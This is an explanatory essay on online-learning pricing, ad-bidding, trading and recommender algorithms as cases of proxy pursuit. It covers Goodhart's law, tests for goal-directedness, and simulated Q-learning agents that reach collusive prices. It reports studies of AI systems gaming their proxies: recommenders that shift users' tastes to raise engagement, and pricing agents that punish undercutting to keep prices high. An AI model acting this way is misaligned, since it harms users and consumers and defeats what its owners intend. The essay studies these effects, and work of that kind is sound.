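# Pricing, bidding and trading algorithms that learn in live markets, and what they show about proxy pursuit

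## What these algorithms are and how they learn

Pricing, bidding and trading algorithms are programs that set the price of a product, the bid for an advertising slot or the size of an order on a financial exchange, without a person approving each decision. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used them for decades, mostly as rules that people wrote. Some newer programs set a price, record what it earned and use the result to adjust the next one. This is called online learning, where "online" means that the program learns while it is in use.

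### Three ordinary cases

When someone types a search or loads a web page, advertisers' bids in a fast auction decide whose advert appears. An auto-bidder places those bids. The advertiser gives it a high-level goal and some constraints, as *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) explains, and no longer has to enter a bid for each group of keywords. A common constraint is a target cost per acquisition: the average amount the advertiser will pay for one conversion, meaning a sale or a sign-up. In the example in Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, the advertiser sets a target of 10 dollars, and the system seeks as many conversions as the budget allows at that average cost. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives a simple formula for such a bidder:

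bid = multiplier × target × predicted probability of conversion

With a multiplier of 1, a target of 10 dollars and a 3% chance that this person converts, the bid is 30 cents. If the winner pays its own bid and the prediction is right, a hundred such adverts cost 30 dollars and bring three conversions, at 10 dollars each. In auctions where the winner pays less than it bid, the multiplier can go above 1 without exceeding the target. Meeting the target depends on the prediction, and Google warns advertisers that the actual conversion rate can be higher or lower than predicted.

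A repricer does a similar job for a shop. It watches competitors' prices and stock and changes the shop's own prices, often within minutes and across thousands of products. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) reproduces a rule from one commercial tool: stay 5 euros above the cheapest competitor, provided that the price covers cost plus 5 euros. On Amazon, much of the competition is for the Buy Box, the button through which most purchases are made. Amazon assigns it to one seller at a time.

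The third case comes from finance. If a pension fund sells a million shares in one order, it pushes down the price it gets, so a broker's execution agent splits the order into pieces and spreads them over the day. At each step the agent takes in the time left, the shares still unsold and the state of the market, and outputs a trade size. Its score depends on the prices it gets, often compared with a benchmark such as the day's volume-weighted average price. Verdict, a business technology outlet, describes one such commercial system, Aiden, which the Royal Bank of Canada launched in 2020 and which uses reinforcement learning (explained below).

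### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these systems has a number to increase or a target to meet. That number is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the owner, or society, wants. An advertiser wants extra sales but can only count the sales that a tracking rule credits to an advert. Suppose that loyal customers buy 10% of the time whether or not they see the advert, while strangers buy 1% of the time without it and 3% of the time with it. A bidder working from predicted conversions offers a dollar for each loyal customer and 30 cents for each stranger. Yet a thousand adverts shown to loyal customers yield 100 credited sales, none of them new, while a thousand shown to strangers yield 30 credited sales, of which 20 are new. As long as the advertiser bid the same for everybody, credited sales and new sales rose and fell together. Bidding to maximise credited sales breaks that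 link, because it favours customers who would have bought anyway. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that tracked something well tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimise the measure itself.

### What each kind of learner gives credit for

The three main learning methods differ in what data they receive and in which consequences of an action count towards its score.

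The simplest is a model fitted to logs of past situations, the actions that people or an earlier system took in them, and the outcomes. The model predicts the outcome of each possible action, and the system picks the action with the best prediction. Because the model is fitted without trials of its own, its predictions reflect whatever outcomes accompanied each action in the logs, whether or not the action caused them. For example, a hotel charges more in August, when its rooms would fill anyway, so a model that ignores the season will associate high rates with full rooms. Careful statistical analysis can remove some of this error, and so can logs in which someone varied the prices at random. But the released model can't detect its errors without new data.

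A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. The name comes from the gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each option's payoff and usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks another to learn about it, which is called exploration. A simple version picks the price with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random price the rest of the time. After each trial, the algorithm moves its estimate for the chosen option slightly towards the reward it received. It learns nothing about the options it didn't choose. More elaborate versions keep separate estimates for different situations, such as mobile and desktop visitors.

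A bandit algorithm credits each action only with its immediate reward. If a high price in March drives customers away for good, the algorithm counts the lost sales in April against whatever price it is trying then.

Reinforcement learning covers delayed consequences too. Here the program distinguishes between states, a state being a summary of the situation that can include the recent past, for example the prices that both sellers charged yesterday. An action earns credit for its reward now and for the state it leads to. Q-learning, the method in many of the best-known simulations in which pricing agents reach high prices, does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the program changes one entry:

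Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum runs over all actions *a′* available in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each experience changes the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose a shop and its one rival both charged 10 euros yesterday, and that α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. In this state the shop's table holds 49.8 for keeping the price and 50 for cutting it to 8 euros, so the program cuts. The cut brings in customers, and the day's profit is 8 euros instead of the usual 5. The new state is "we charged 8, the rival charged 10", and the best entry in the table for that state is only 40, because earlier visits to it led to low profits. The bracket comes to 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44, and the new entry for cutting is 0.9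 × 50 + 0.1 × 44 = 49.4. That is below 49.8, so the next time both prices are 10, the program will keep its price unless it is exploring.

A bandit algorithm would instead have raised its estimate of the cut's value. With an old estimate of 6 euros and the same learning rate, a profit of 8 lifts the estimate to 6.2. Q-learning with γ at zero and a single state is a bandit algorithm. The table doesn't record why the days after a cut were poor. The rival may have responded to the cut, or the shop's own later experiments may have reduced profit, and the shop would need further tests to distinguish these explanations.

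Learning this way is slow. With nine possible prices and a memory of both sellers' last price, the table has 81 states and 729 entries. Even if visits were spread evenly, trying each entry 50 times would take about a hundred years at one price change a day, or 25 days at one a minute. Many systems therefore replace the table with a neural network, which applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. This is called deep reinforcement learning, and Aiden uses it. Exploration also costs money, because the shop has to charge prices that look bad in order to learn about them.

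### Learners, fixed rules and released models

A program can react quickly to the market without learning from it. A fixed-rule repricer, for example, can match a rival's price cut within minutes without ever changing how it responds. For a laboratory experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a small version of a commercial repricing dashboard. Participants chose a starting price, a rule for when they held the Buy Box, a rule for when they had lost it, and what to do at the price limits. Even this simplified version allows 67,068 distinct strategies. None of them learns, but pairs of them can sustain any price on the scale, with neither seller able to gain by switching strategy. High prices and fast retaliation therefore don't prove that an algorithm is learning. In such a market, the pursuit of profit may come entirely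 from the people who choose the rules and can change them when the results disappoint.

Other systems do some or all of their learning in simulation. Experiments on real customers are expensive, as Calzolari and Hanspach note, so developers often train self-learning repricers at least partly in simulated markets first. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) describes training an execution agent in a simulator to avoid the cost and risk of live experiments, and adds that developers can keep adapting the agent with live results after release. If they don't, the agent trades with a frozen policy, a learned strategy that no longer updates. Such a policy may account for the delayed effects of its actions, but only those the simulator included.

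The auto-bidder is a mixed case. Its conversion forecasts come from a model of past data, but its multiplier can change during the campaign in response to spending and conversions. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) treats the whole bidder as an online learner, which is reasonable for the mathematics but doesn't show how any commercial product works. Google says that its bidder uses the campaign's history and signals available at the moment of the auction. That description fits a frequently refitted model as well as it fits a system that experiments.

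### What is known about the kinds that firms use

Little is publicly known about the algorithms firms use, and the quality of the evidence varies by industry. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that firms seldom disclose the details of their pricing algorithms because rivals could exploit them.

The broadest survey of repricing tools for online retail is by Calzolari and Hanspach, published in the *Journal of Competition Law and Economics* in 2025. They catalogued 185 tools from 130 companies. Vendors advertised 101 of these (55%) as using AI and 50 (27%) as self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check these claims against the software, and vendors have reason to inflate them. The figures count products on offer, so they don't show how many sellers use each one, and they exclude tools that large retailers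 build for themselves. Amazon offers sellers a free repricer that runs on simple fixed rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues state that rule-based tools remain "vastly more prevalent" in e-commerce than complex AI or reinforcement learning, but the study they cite dates from 2023.

The evidence on airlines is better because a public authority put the question to the companies. *Pricing Algorithms in Passenger Air Transport on Domestic Routes* (2025), a report by the Italian competition authority (AGCM) on flights to and from Sicily and Sardinia, found that carriers still rely largely on fare classes that managers define in advance. Demand and the number of seats sold determine which class is on sale. Machine learning was not yet in wide use, though several carriers were testing it on a limited scale. Some also showed randomly chosen customers different prices for the same flight to measure how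 strongly demand responds. This is exploration in the live market, whether a program or an analyst learns from the results. The inquiry covered only Italian island routes, but each carrier runs the same system across its whole network, so the finding probably applies beyond those routes.

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* reports strong adoption of automated bidding, but the learning rules inside these systems remain unclear. In trading, Aiden is a deployed example. Verdict's account says only that it can adapt to changes in the market, so it is not clear how much it keeps learning after release. Other work looks more tentative. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026), published on the large trading firm's own blog, presents reinforcement learning for trading decisions as an intern's research project.

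*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses job advertisements to estimate indirectly how common AI pricing is across the American economy. The share of pricing job postings that ask for AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010, but it was only 1.5% at its peak in 2021. The advertisements also don't show whether the new employees will build demand forecasts or systems that experiment on customers.

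Competition authorities are similarly cautious. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) still calls it a "hypothetical risk" that algorithms might learn by themselves to keep prices high, and notes the lack of cases. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's CMA, finds that pricing algorithms have become much more common and more sophisticated, but acknowledges that the present reality of AI agents "may be modest". On this evidence, whether a given pricing algorithm learns by acting has to be shown case by case, not assumed.

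Learning by acting may make these systems a better example of proxy pursuit than the recommender, which is the usual example of a deployed system that goes wrong because of its proxy. A recommender ranks posts or videos by predicted clicks or viewing time and ends up promoting material that holds attention without doing users much good. But a recommender fitted to logged data may only be sorting by a score, with nothing in it that selects content for the effect it will have. A system that learns by acting tries something, measures the result on its proxy and adjusts what it does, which looks much closer to pursuing the proxy as a goal. Whether it is closer depends on what counts as pursuit, for which the next section sets out five tests, and on what researchers have observed in each case.

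## What would count as evidence of goal-directed proxy pursuit

A program can raise its proxy without pursuing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that links each situation to an action, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that prices for profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Another example is a rock that happens to fit a pipe. It cuts the flow of water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

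### Agency as adaptation

The definition comes with an experiment. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Heading right yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for heading left, so a mouse that wants cheese heads right. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left, because that is now the best way to reach the right-hand square. If the mouse keeps heading right, it was only following a habit.

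Another change distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the cheese arrives wherever the mouse stands, a cheese-seeking mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. An experimenter could run the same test on a pricing program by crediting it with a fixed profit whatever it charges. If its prices no longer depend on its rival's behavior after it has had enough time to relearn, then it was pursuing profit, and high prices were a means to that.

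The goal a program appears to have depends on which quantities the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the true goal, the things that directly affect that goal will look like the goal. An analyst who records a program's prices but not its profits may therefore conclude that its goal is high prices.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, while a frozen policy generally doesn't,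 because it stays the same when its actions start to have different effects. A frozen policy can still react to a rival's price cut, as a fixed-rule repricer can.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

This definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it seeks a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the assumed goal-seeker picks each action with a probability proportional to

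exp(β × expected payoff of the action)

where β sets how reliably it picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random. The analyst finds the β that best predicts what the system did, and then computes

score = average log probability of the system's actions − log(1 / number of available actions)

A mouse that sees the cheese and walks towards it eight times in ten scores 0.19. This is the difference between the average log probability of the best prediction, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and that of a coin toss, −0.69. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese or always avoids it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Both get the same score because it measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, in either direction.

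The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, and it is lower when a goal is easy to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal covered one square and 21.4 when it covered two, because more policies then do well. By the same logic, high profits are weak evidence of goal-directedness in a market where almost any strategy would earn them. If the set of candidate goals is flexible enough, any system that acts predictably gets the top score for the goal of taking its own actions. Testing whether a pricing program is directed at its own high prices is therefore uninformative, and the candidate goal has to be something that the prices bring about, such as profit.

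The score has two serious limits. An analyst can't compute it from records alone and needs to run different policies in the same environment, which outsiders can rarely do in a live market. The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions the analyst tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use may distinguish a true goal from one that was merely correlated with it, but they leave this to future work.

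### Hidden incentives to change one's own data

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second. The paper defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change in a program's input data that the program itself caused. It calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

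Krueger and colleagues' simplest test is a game in which a learner's last choice affects its current reward. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next round's reward. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −½. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so they should have ignored the next round's reward and defected, as ordinary learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, yet with large populations the learners often cooperated, because the outer loop exposed them to an incentive that the inner training did not.

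A short-sighted learner can look as if it were investing in the future, which makes it harder to judge a program by its conduct. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program could not observe its previous move, so it was a bandit algorithm. It explored one time in ten and otherwise usually repeated its last action. Cooperation therefore tended to follow cooperation and earn 0, while defection tended to follow defection and earn −½, so the program's estimates did not separate the effect of each action from the effect of the one before.

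Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news site. Each article shown raises a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike their top story visit less. With the outer loop, accuracy rose sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The simulation allowed such drift by design, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is on a real site.

### Five tests

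These definitions and experiments suggest five tests for a deployed or simulated system.

1. The system's own actions produced its training data. A program that tries prices itself can learn what they cause, unlike the hotel model fitted to past rates. The evidence for this usually has to come from code, documents or a known experimental design.

2. The system gets credit for later effects of its actions. Q-learning with a discount factor above zero gives such credit, and a bandit algorithm doesn't. The place to look is the learning rule: the discount factor, or the period over which later sales count. Conduct alone can mislead, as the cooperating bandit algorithm shows.

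3. Its behaviour changes when the consequences change. This is the definition in *Discovering Agents* turned into an experiment, and someone has to alter what the actions lead to. It matters whether learning is switched on, since a program may adapt while it learns and fail to adapt once frozen. Pricing researchers often use the related forced-deviation test, in which they make one agent change its price and watch how the rival responds.

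4. It still reaches for the same outcome with new rivals or in a new market. The actions may differ, and often should. A program that earned high profits by copying one rival's price will need another method against a rival that never moves. Success with people whom the system has already influenced may not carry over either. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a worst case in which an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

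5. Where proxy and intended aim part, it follows the proxy. An ad bidder that favours loyal customers over persuadable strangers does this. While the two go together, behaviour can't tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence one quantity only through another, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate one. So a high score for the proxy means little until someone finds a case where the two conflict. The test also requires saying whose aim is at stake, since an advertiser, an advertising platform and a regulator may want different things.

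The strongest evidence is that a program changes its behavior when the consequences of its actions change, and that it keeps pursuing the proxy when the proxy conflicts with the intended aim. A program that does both is pursuing a proxy in a goal-directed way, even if it is short-sighted. A bandit algorithm can pursue its immediate reward this way. Knowing whether a program learns from data its own actions produce, and whether it credits those actions with their later effects, helps explain how it could come to pursue the proxy and how far ahead it looks. Testing it in new settings shows whether the behavior was more than a habit that suited one market.

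### The recommender fitted to logs

A video site might log each video it shows, who saw it and whether they clicked. Staff fit a model to these logs to predict clicks, then release it and don't update it. Suppose one video makes a viewer more likely to click on conspiracy theories for the next month. The log records each later click in a separate entry, credited to the video on the screen at the time. The original video's entry shows only whether the viewer clicked on that video, and the fitting procedure compares the model's prediction with that outcome alone. Two videos with the same chance of a click therefore get the same score, even if one of them changes what the viewer clicks on later.

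Such a recommender does badly on four of the tests. An earlier system chose the videos in its logs, it is not rewarded for later effects, its ranking rule does not change when viewers start to respond differently, and it keeps applying the old patterns on a site with different viewers. But it does follow the proxy when the proxy and the aim diverge. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) gives an example in which a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail may predict clicks well until low-quality videos start to use it as bait. A model fitted to the earlier data would rank those videos highly. A program that merely sorts by a score can therefore follow its proxy in ways that harm users.

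Kenton and colleagues are less willing to rule out goal-directed influence by the recommender. They re-examine a proposal to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks. Staff would commonly fit that model to past user data, so if people had reacted differently to recommended content, the predicted clicks and the recommendations would have been different too. Kenton and colleagues argue that, on one plausible reading, the system therefore influences people in a goal-directed way. This is correct for the system together with its training. How much influence this argument covers depends on which clicks the model predicts. If the model predicts total clicks over the next month, the recommender can favour a video for its effect on the viewer, but it has little opportunity to do so if the model predicts only the click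 on the video now on offer.

### Retraining, experiments and delayed rewards

Few large platforms fit a model once and leave it alone. If staff refit it every week, its own recommendations help to produce the next week's data. Researchers call the study of such loops performative prediction, because the predictions change what they predict. In words, the usual retraining rule is

next model = the model with the smallest average error on the data that the current model produced

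Suppose 20% of users would click on football if the site never promoted it. The site moves football up the page as the model's forecast rises, so each 10 points in the forecast adds 5 points to the share who click. A forecast of 20% leads to 30% clicking, the refitted forecast of 30% leads to 35%, and with further refitting the forecast settles at 40%, where it matches the share who click. *Performative Prediction* (2020) sets out the conditions under which retraining settles at such a stable point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the results to some cases in which the model strongly affects its own data.

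A stable point generally doesn't minimise error. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the average squared error at a forecast of 40% is 0.24. A forecast of zero would bury football, so only 20% of users would click and the error would be 0.20. That forecast would be wrong, but its error would be lower because users would be more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning from steering, and the forecast of zero is steering. Retraining doesn't search for such a forecast, because each round takes the previous round's users as given. Weekly refitting trains the recommender on data it helped produce and lets it adapt to changed behaviour, but doesn't reward it for changing that behaviour.

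*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment that shows this kind of adaptation on a real platform. The platform ran a temporary campaign as part of its content moderation. The recommender learned from the behaviour that the campaign induced and shifted the mix of content in people's feeds, which made a temporary rise in engagement persist. The experiment is good evidence that a deployed recommender responds to altered behaviour, but because the company's campaign started the change, it is poor evidence that a recommender alters behaviour for later gain.

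In an A/B test, staff give two versions of the recommender to randomly chosen groups of users for some weeks and keep the version with more engagement. If one version makes its users more inclined to click, the extra clicks they make before the test ends count in its favour. The staff play the same role as the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Those experiments also tested a possible remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. It worked in the simple game but not on the toy news site. In an ordinary A/B test, each version keeps the same users throughout, so it can benefit from its earlier influence on them.

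Some large recommenders now receive direct credit for later effects, rather than only predicting clicks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, with rewards for deeper sessions and for users taking up new interests. The system predicts these rewards alongside immediate engagement. Live A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest has deployed the system in several parts of its service. The A/B tests are better evidence than the predictions that the effects are real, because predictions from logs can mistake correlation for cause.

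Reinforcement learning removes most of the remaining contrast, at least in simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes change with what they see and who behave more predictably in some regions of taste than in others. A far-sighted recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users strongly towards one region, and a short-sighted version did so less. The far-sighted recommender earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71) but scored lower when the chosen items were valued by the users' original tastes (−0.08 against 1.99).

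In another run, the recommender trained only against a model of users fitted to logged interactions. It also shifted tastes, scoring 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 when judged by the original tastes. A system can therefore be rewarded for changing people without collecting any data of its own. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to shift tastes, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

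### The company as the optimiser

One can object that the pursuit belongs to the whole system, including the engineers, so comparing a recommender with a pricing program examines too little of it. Engineers choose a target, fit models, try them on live users, keep the winners and replace the target when it disappoints. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that YouTube moved its main targets from click-through rate to watch time and session length in 2011–2012, while it was working to make its advertising business viable at scale. Together, the engineers, experiments and model learn from their own actions and adapt when the consequences change, as a thermostat and its designers do on a smaller scale. On this view, an ad bidder differs from a recommender only in that more of this loop runs inside the program.

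The objection is right about companies, and it follows from the definition that Kenton and colleagues give. The recommender may still serve as well as any pricing program to show whether organisations that optimise a measured quantity pursue it at the expense of what people want. It is less suited to showing what a program does when it has only a number to increase, because the engineers have aims of their own and can notice a harmful side effect and refuse to release the version that causes it. They also select less intensively, comparing a limited number of versions over weeks, while the outer loop in the simulations copied the most successful learners every few steps.

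The same difficulty affects pricing, since the owner of a fixed-rule repricer may do all the adapting by editing the rules. To test whether the program itself adapts, an experimenter can forbid edits for a while, change the outcomes its prices produce, and see whether it still adjusts its policy.

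## How simulated pricing agents reach high prices

In a simulation, the experimenter writes both the pricing programs and the market, and so knows how the programs learn and how their prices affect the market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built a simulated market that much later work reuses in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In this market, two programs that can't communicate and start with no knowledge of their customers learn to charge well above the competitive price.

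### The market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. A standard formula, logit demand, gives the share of customers who choose firm *i*:

share of *i* = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

profit of *i* = (pᵢ − c) × share of *i*

Here *p* is a price, a = 2 is the quality of both products, and c = 1 is the unit cost. The parameter μ = 0.25 sets how different the products seem to customers. When μ is lower, more customers switch products over a small price difference. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing.

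The Nash price is the price at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. In this market it is 1.473. Since exp((2 − 1.473)/0.25) is 8.23, each firm serves 8.23/17.46, or 47%, of customers at that price and earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is 1.925. At that price each firm serves only 36% of customers but earns 0.337. Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive.

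| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| First charges 1.662, second 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The last row shows the best undercut. If its rival charges 1.925, a firm earns the most in a single period by charging 1.662. It then gets 62% of the customers and earns 0.074 more profit than if it also charged 1.925. If the firms met only once, each would have a reason to cut its price.

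They meet repeatedly, though, and a reaction from the rival can wipe out the gain. Suppose that after an undercut both firms charge the Nash price for one period and then go back to 1.925. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, the two periods are worth:

keeping the price: 0.337 + 0.95 × 0.337 = 0.657

undercutting, then one period at the Nash price: 0.412 + 0.95 × 0.223 = 0.624

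The undercut loses money. The firm that made it can't avoid the loss by choosing a different price in the second period, because 0.223 is the most it can earn against a rival charging the Nash price. If the rival had kept charging 1.925, the firm would have earned 0.732 over the two periods by undercutting and then returning to the old price. A program needs to remember only one period to follow such a rule: charge 1.925 if both firms charged the same price last period, and 1.473 otherwise.

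Whether the undercut is profitable also depends on the agent's patience. With a discount factor below about 0.65, it is profitable even though one period of Nash pricing follows. Below about 0.39, it is profitable even if the rival never raises its price again.

### How the programs learn

Each firm uses Q-learning with a table, as in the shop example in the first section. It can choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The program observes both prices and its own profit, but not the demand formula.

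Each program explores less over time, picking a random price in period *t* with probability exp(−βt). In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004 and the learning rate is 0.15. The probability starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Through random exploration alone, a program visits each table entry about 20 times. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions.

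These programs are built to learn from their own actions and are rewarded for the later effects of those actions, so they pass the first two of the five tests.

At first, the rival's next price is random whatever the program does, so there is no reaction to learn about. The most profitable price against such a rival is about 1.58, somewhat above the Nash price. As exploration fades, the rival's next price depends increasingly on what both firms charged before. Any low profits that follow a price cut then reduce the table's estimate for cutting, as they did for the shop.

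### Prices and profits reached

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. In their main setting, the average gain was 85%. They also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for two million periods each. Their price index, which runs from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the monopoly price, had a mean of 0.668 and a standard deviation of 0.184. The mean corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both firms charge that price, each earns 0.322, a profit gain of 87%, so the replication agrees closely with the original. The price index is lower than the profit gain because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price.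 Firms can therefore earn most of the monopoly profit while charging well below the monopoly price.

The averages combine sessions that ended quite differently. In the original experiment, both firms settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, each firm held a constant price but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly repeating every two periods.

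To see whether the high prices depended on looking ahead, Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor. The profit gain fell steadily, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Even 16% may overstate the remaining effect, because the exact Nash price isn't among the 15 options, and two firms that both charge the next price above it already have a gain of 12%. At still lower discount factors the gain rose slightly, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Most of the extra profit in this experiment therefore depends on crediting prices for their later effects, although other kinds of learners can reach high prices without doing so. When the experimenters forced one firm to cut its price, the rival's price fell too, and both then climbed back. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment, an interpretation that the next section examines.

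The result holds in markets where coordination is harder. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. More exploration raised the three-firm figure to about 75%, so part of the drop reflects the larger table the algorithms had to learn rather than a weaker incentive. When one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71%.

A finer price grid lowers prices more, but the two studies disagree about how much. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%, equivalent to a price index of about 0.5. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an index of only 0.24 with 100 prices and 0.23 with 200. Training time probably explains much of the difference. A hundred prices require a table with a million entries, so two million periods allow an average of two visits to each entry. An index of 0.23 also corresponds to a price of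 about 1.58, which is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. On these fine grids the pairs of agents barely differed from one another, as expected if they had learned little beyond how to price against a random rival. Their prices were above the competitive level, but they are poor evidence of coordination.

### When the firms take turns

Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) studies Q-learning firms that take turns setting prices. Each firm keeps its price for two periods, then chooses a new one based only on the rival's current price. With 15 prices, this would shrink the learning table from 3,375 entries to 225. Klein's agents also reached prices above the competitive level, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that the outcome was sensitive to the number of available prices.

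Under turn-taking, each firm commits to its price for two periods. Calvano and colleagues preferred simultaneous moves, partly because pricing software can change a price at any moment, so a firm has no obvious way to make that commitment. Earlier theory and experiments also suggest that the commitment may make coordination easier. Turn-taking is therefore the more favourable setting for high prices, and the results from simultaneous pricing are harder to dismiss.

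### How long learning takes

Q-learning needs a very long time to settle. Sessions in the original study took from about 400,000 periods to several million, with an average of 850,000 at mid-range settings. At that average, settling would take about 97 years at one price an hour, or a year and seven months at one price a minute. Prices begin to rise much earlier. Training in a simulated market beforehand could shorten the wait, but only if what the program learned carries over to its real rivals.

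A program spends only a small part of its learning time visiting the table's entries. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that 20 visits to each of the 3,375 entries take at least 67,500 periods. The program spends most of the remaining time waiting for exploration to fade, because it can't learn to coordinate on high prices while its rival sets prices at random.

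Frick replaced the table with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method with two kinds of neural network. The "critic" estimates how valuable each price is. The "actor" produces an average price and a spread, and the agent draws its next price from that range. The agent reuses past experience in every update. It also learns where to explore, so it can hold its price steady in familiar situations and vary it in uncertain ones. These agents maximise average profit, without discounting. A discount factor of 0.95 suits short periods badly, because if an agent sets one price an hour, profit a day from now counts for only 29% as much as profit now.

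Frick ran 100 simulations of the two-firm market. Profits first fell towards the Nash level and then climbed. After about 50,000 periods the mean profit gain was about 30%, with individual runs between 10% and 60%. At one price an hour, 50,000 periods take almost six years. That is still longer than in the fuel retailing studies Frick cites, where margins rose over a couple of years.

A gain of 30% doesn't by itself show that the agents coordinate, because Frick puts the gain from purely random pricing at 40%. Frick therefore relies on a forced-deviation test, which switched learning off, made one agent undercut its rival for a single period, and compared that agent's profits over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the undercut. In 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%), the undercut did not increase the agent's profits. The abstract describes this as 36%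 of simulations, but the figure is the share of tests of individual agents, two in each simulated market.

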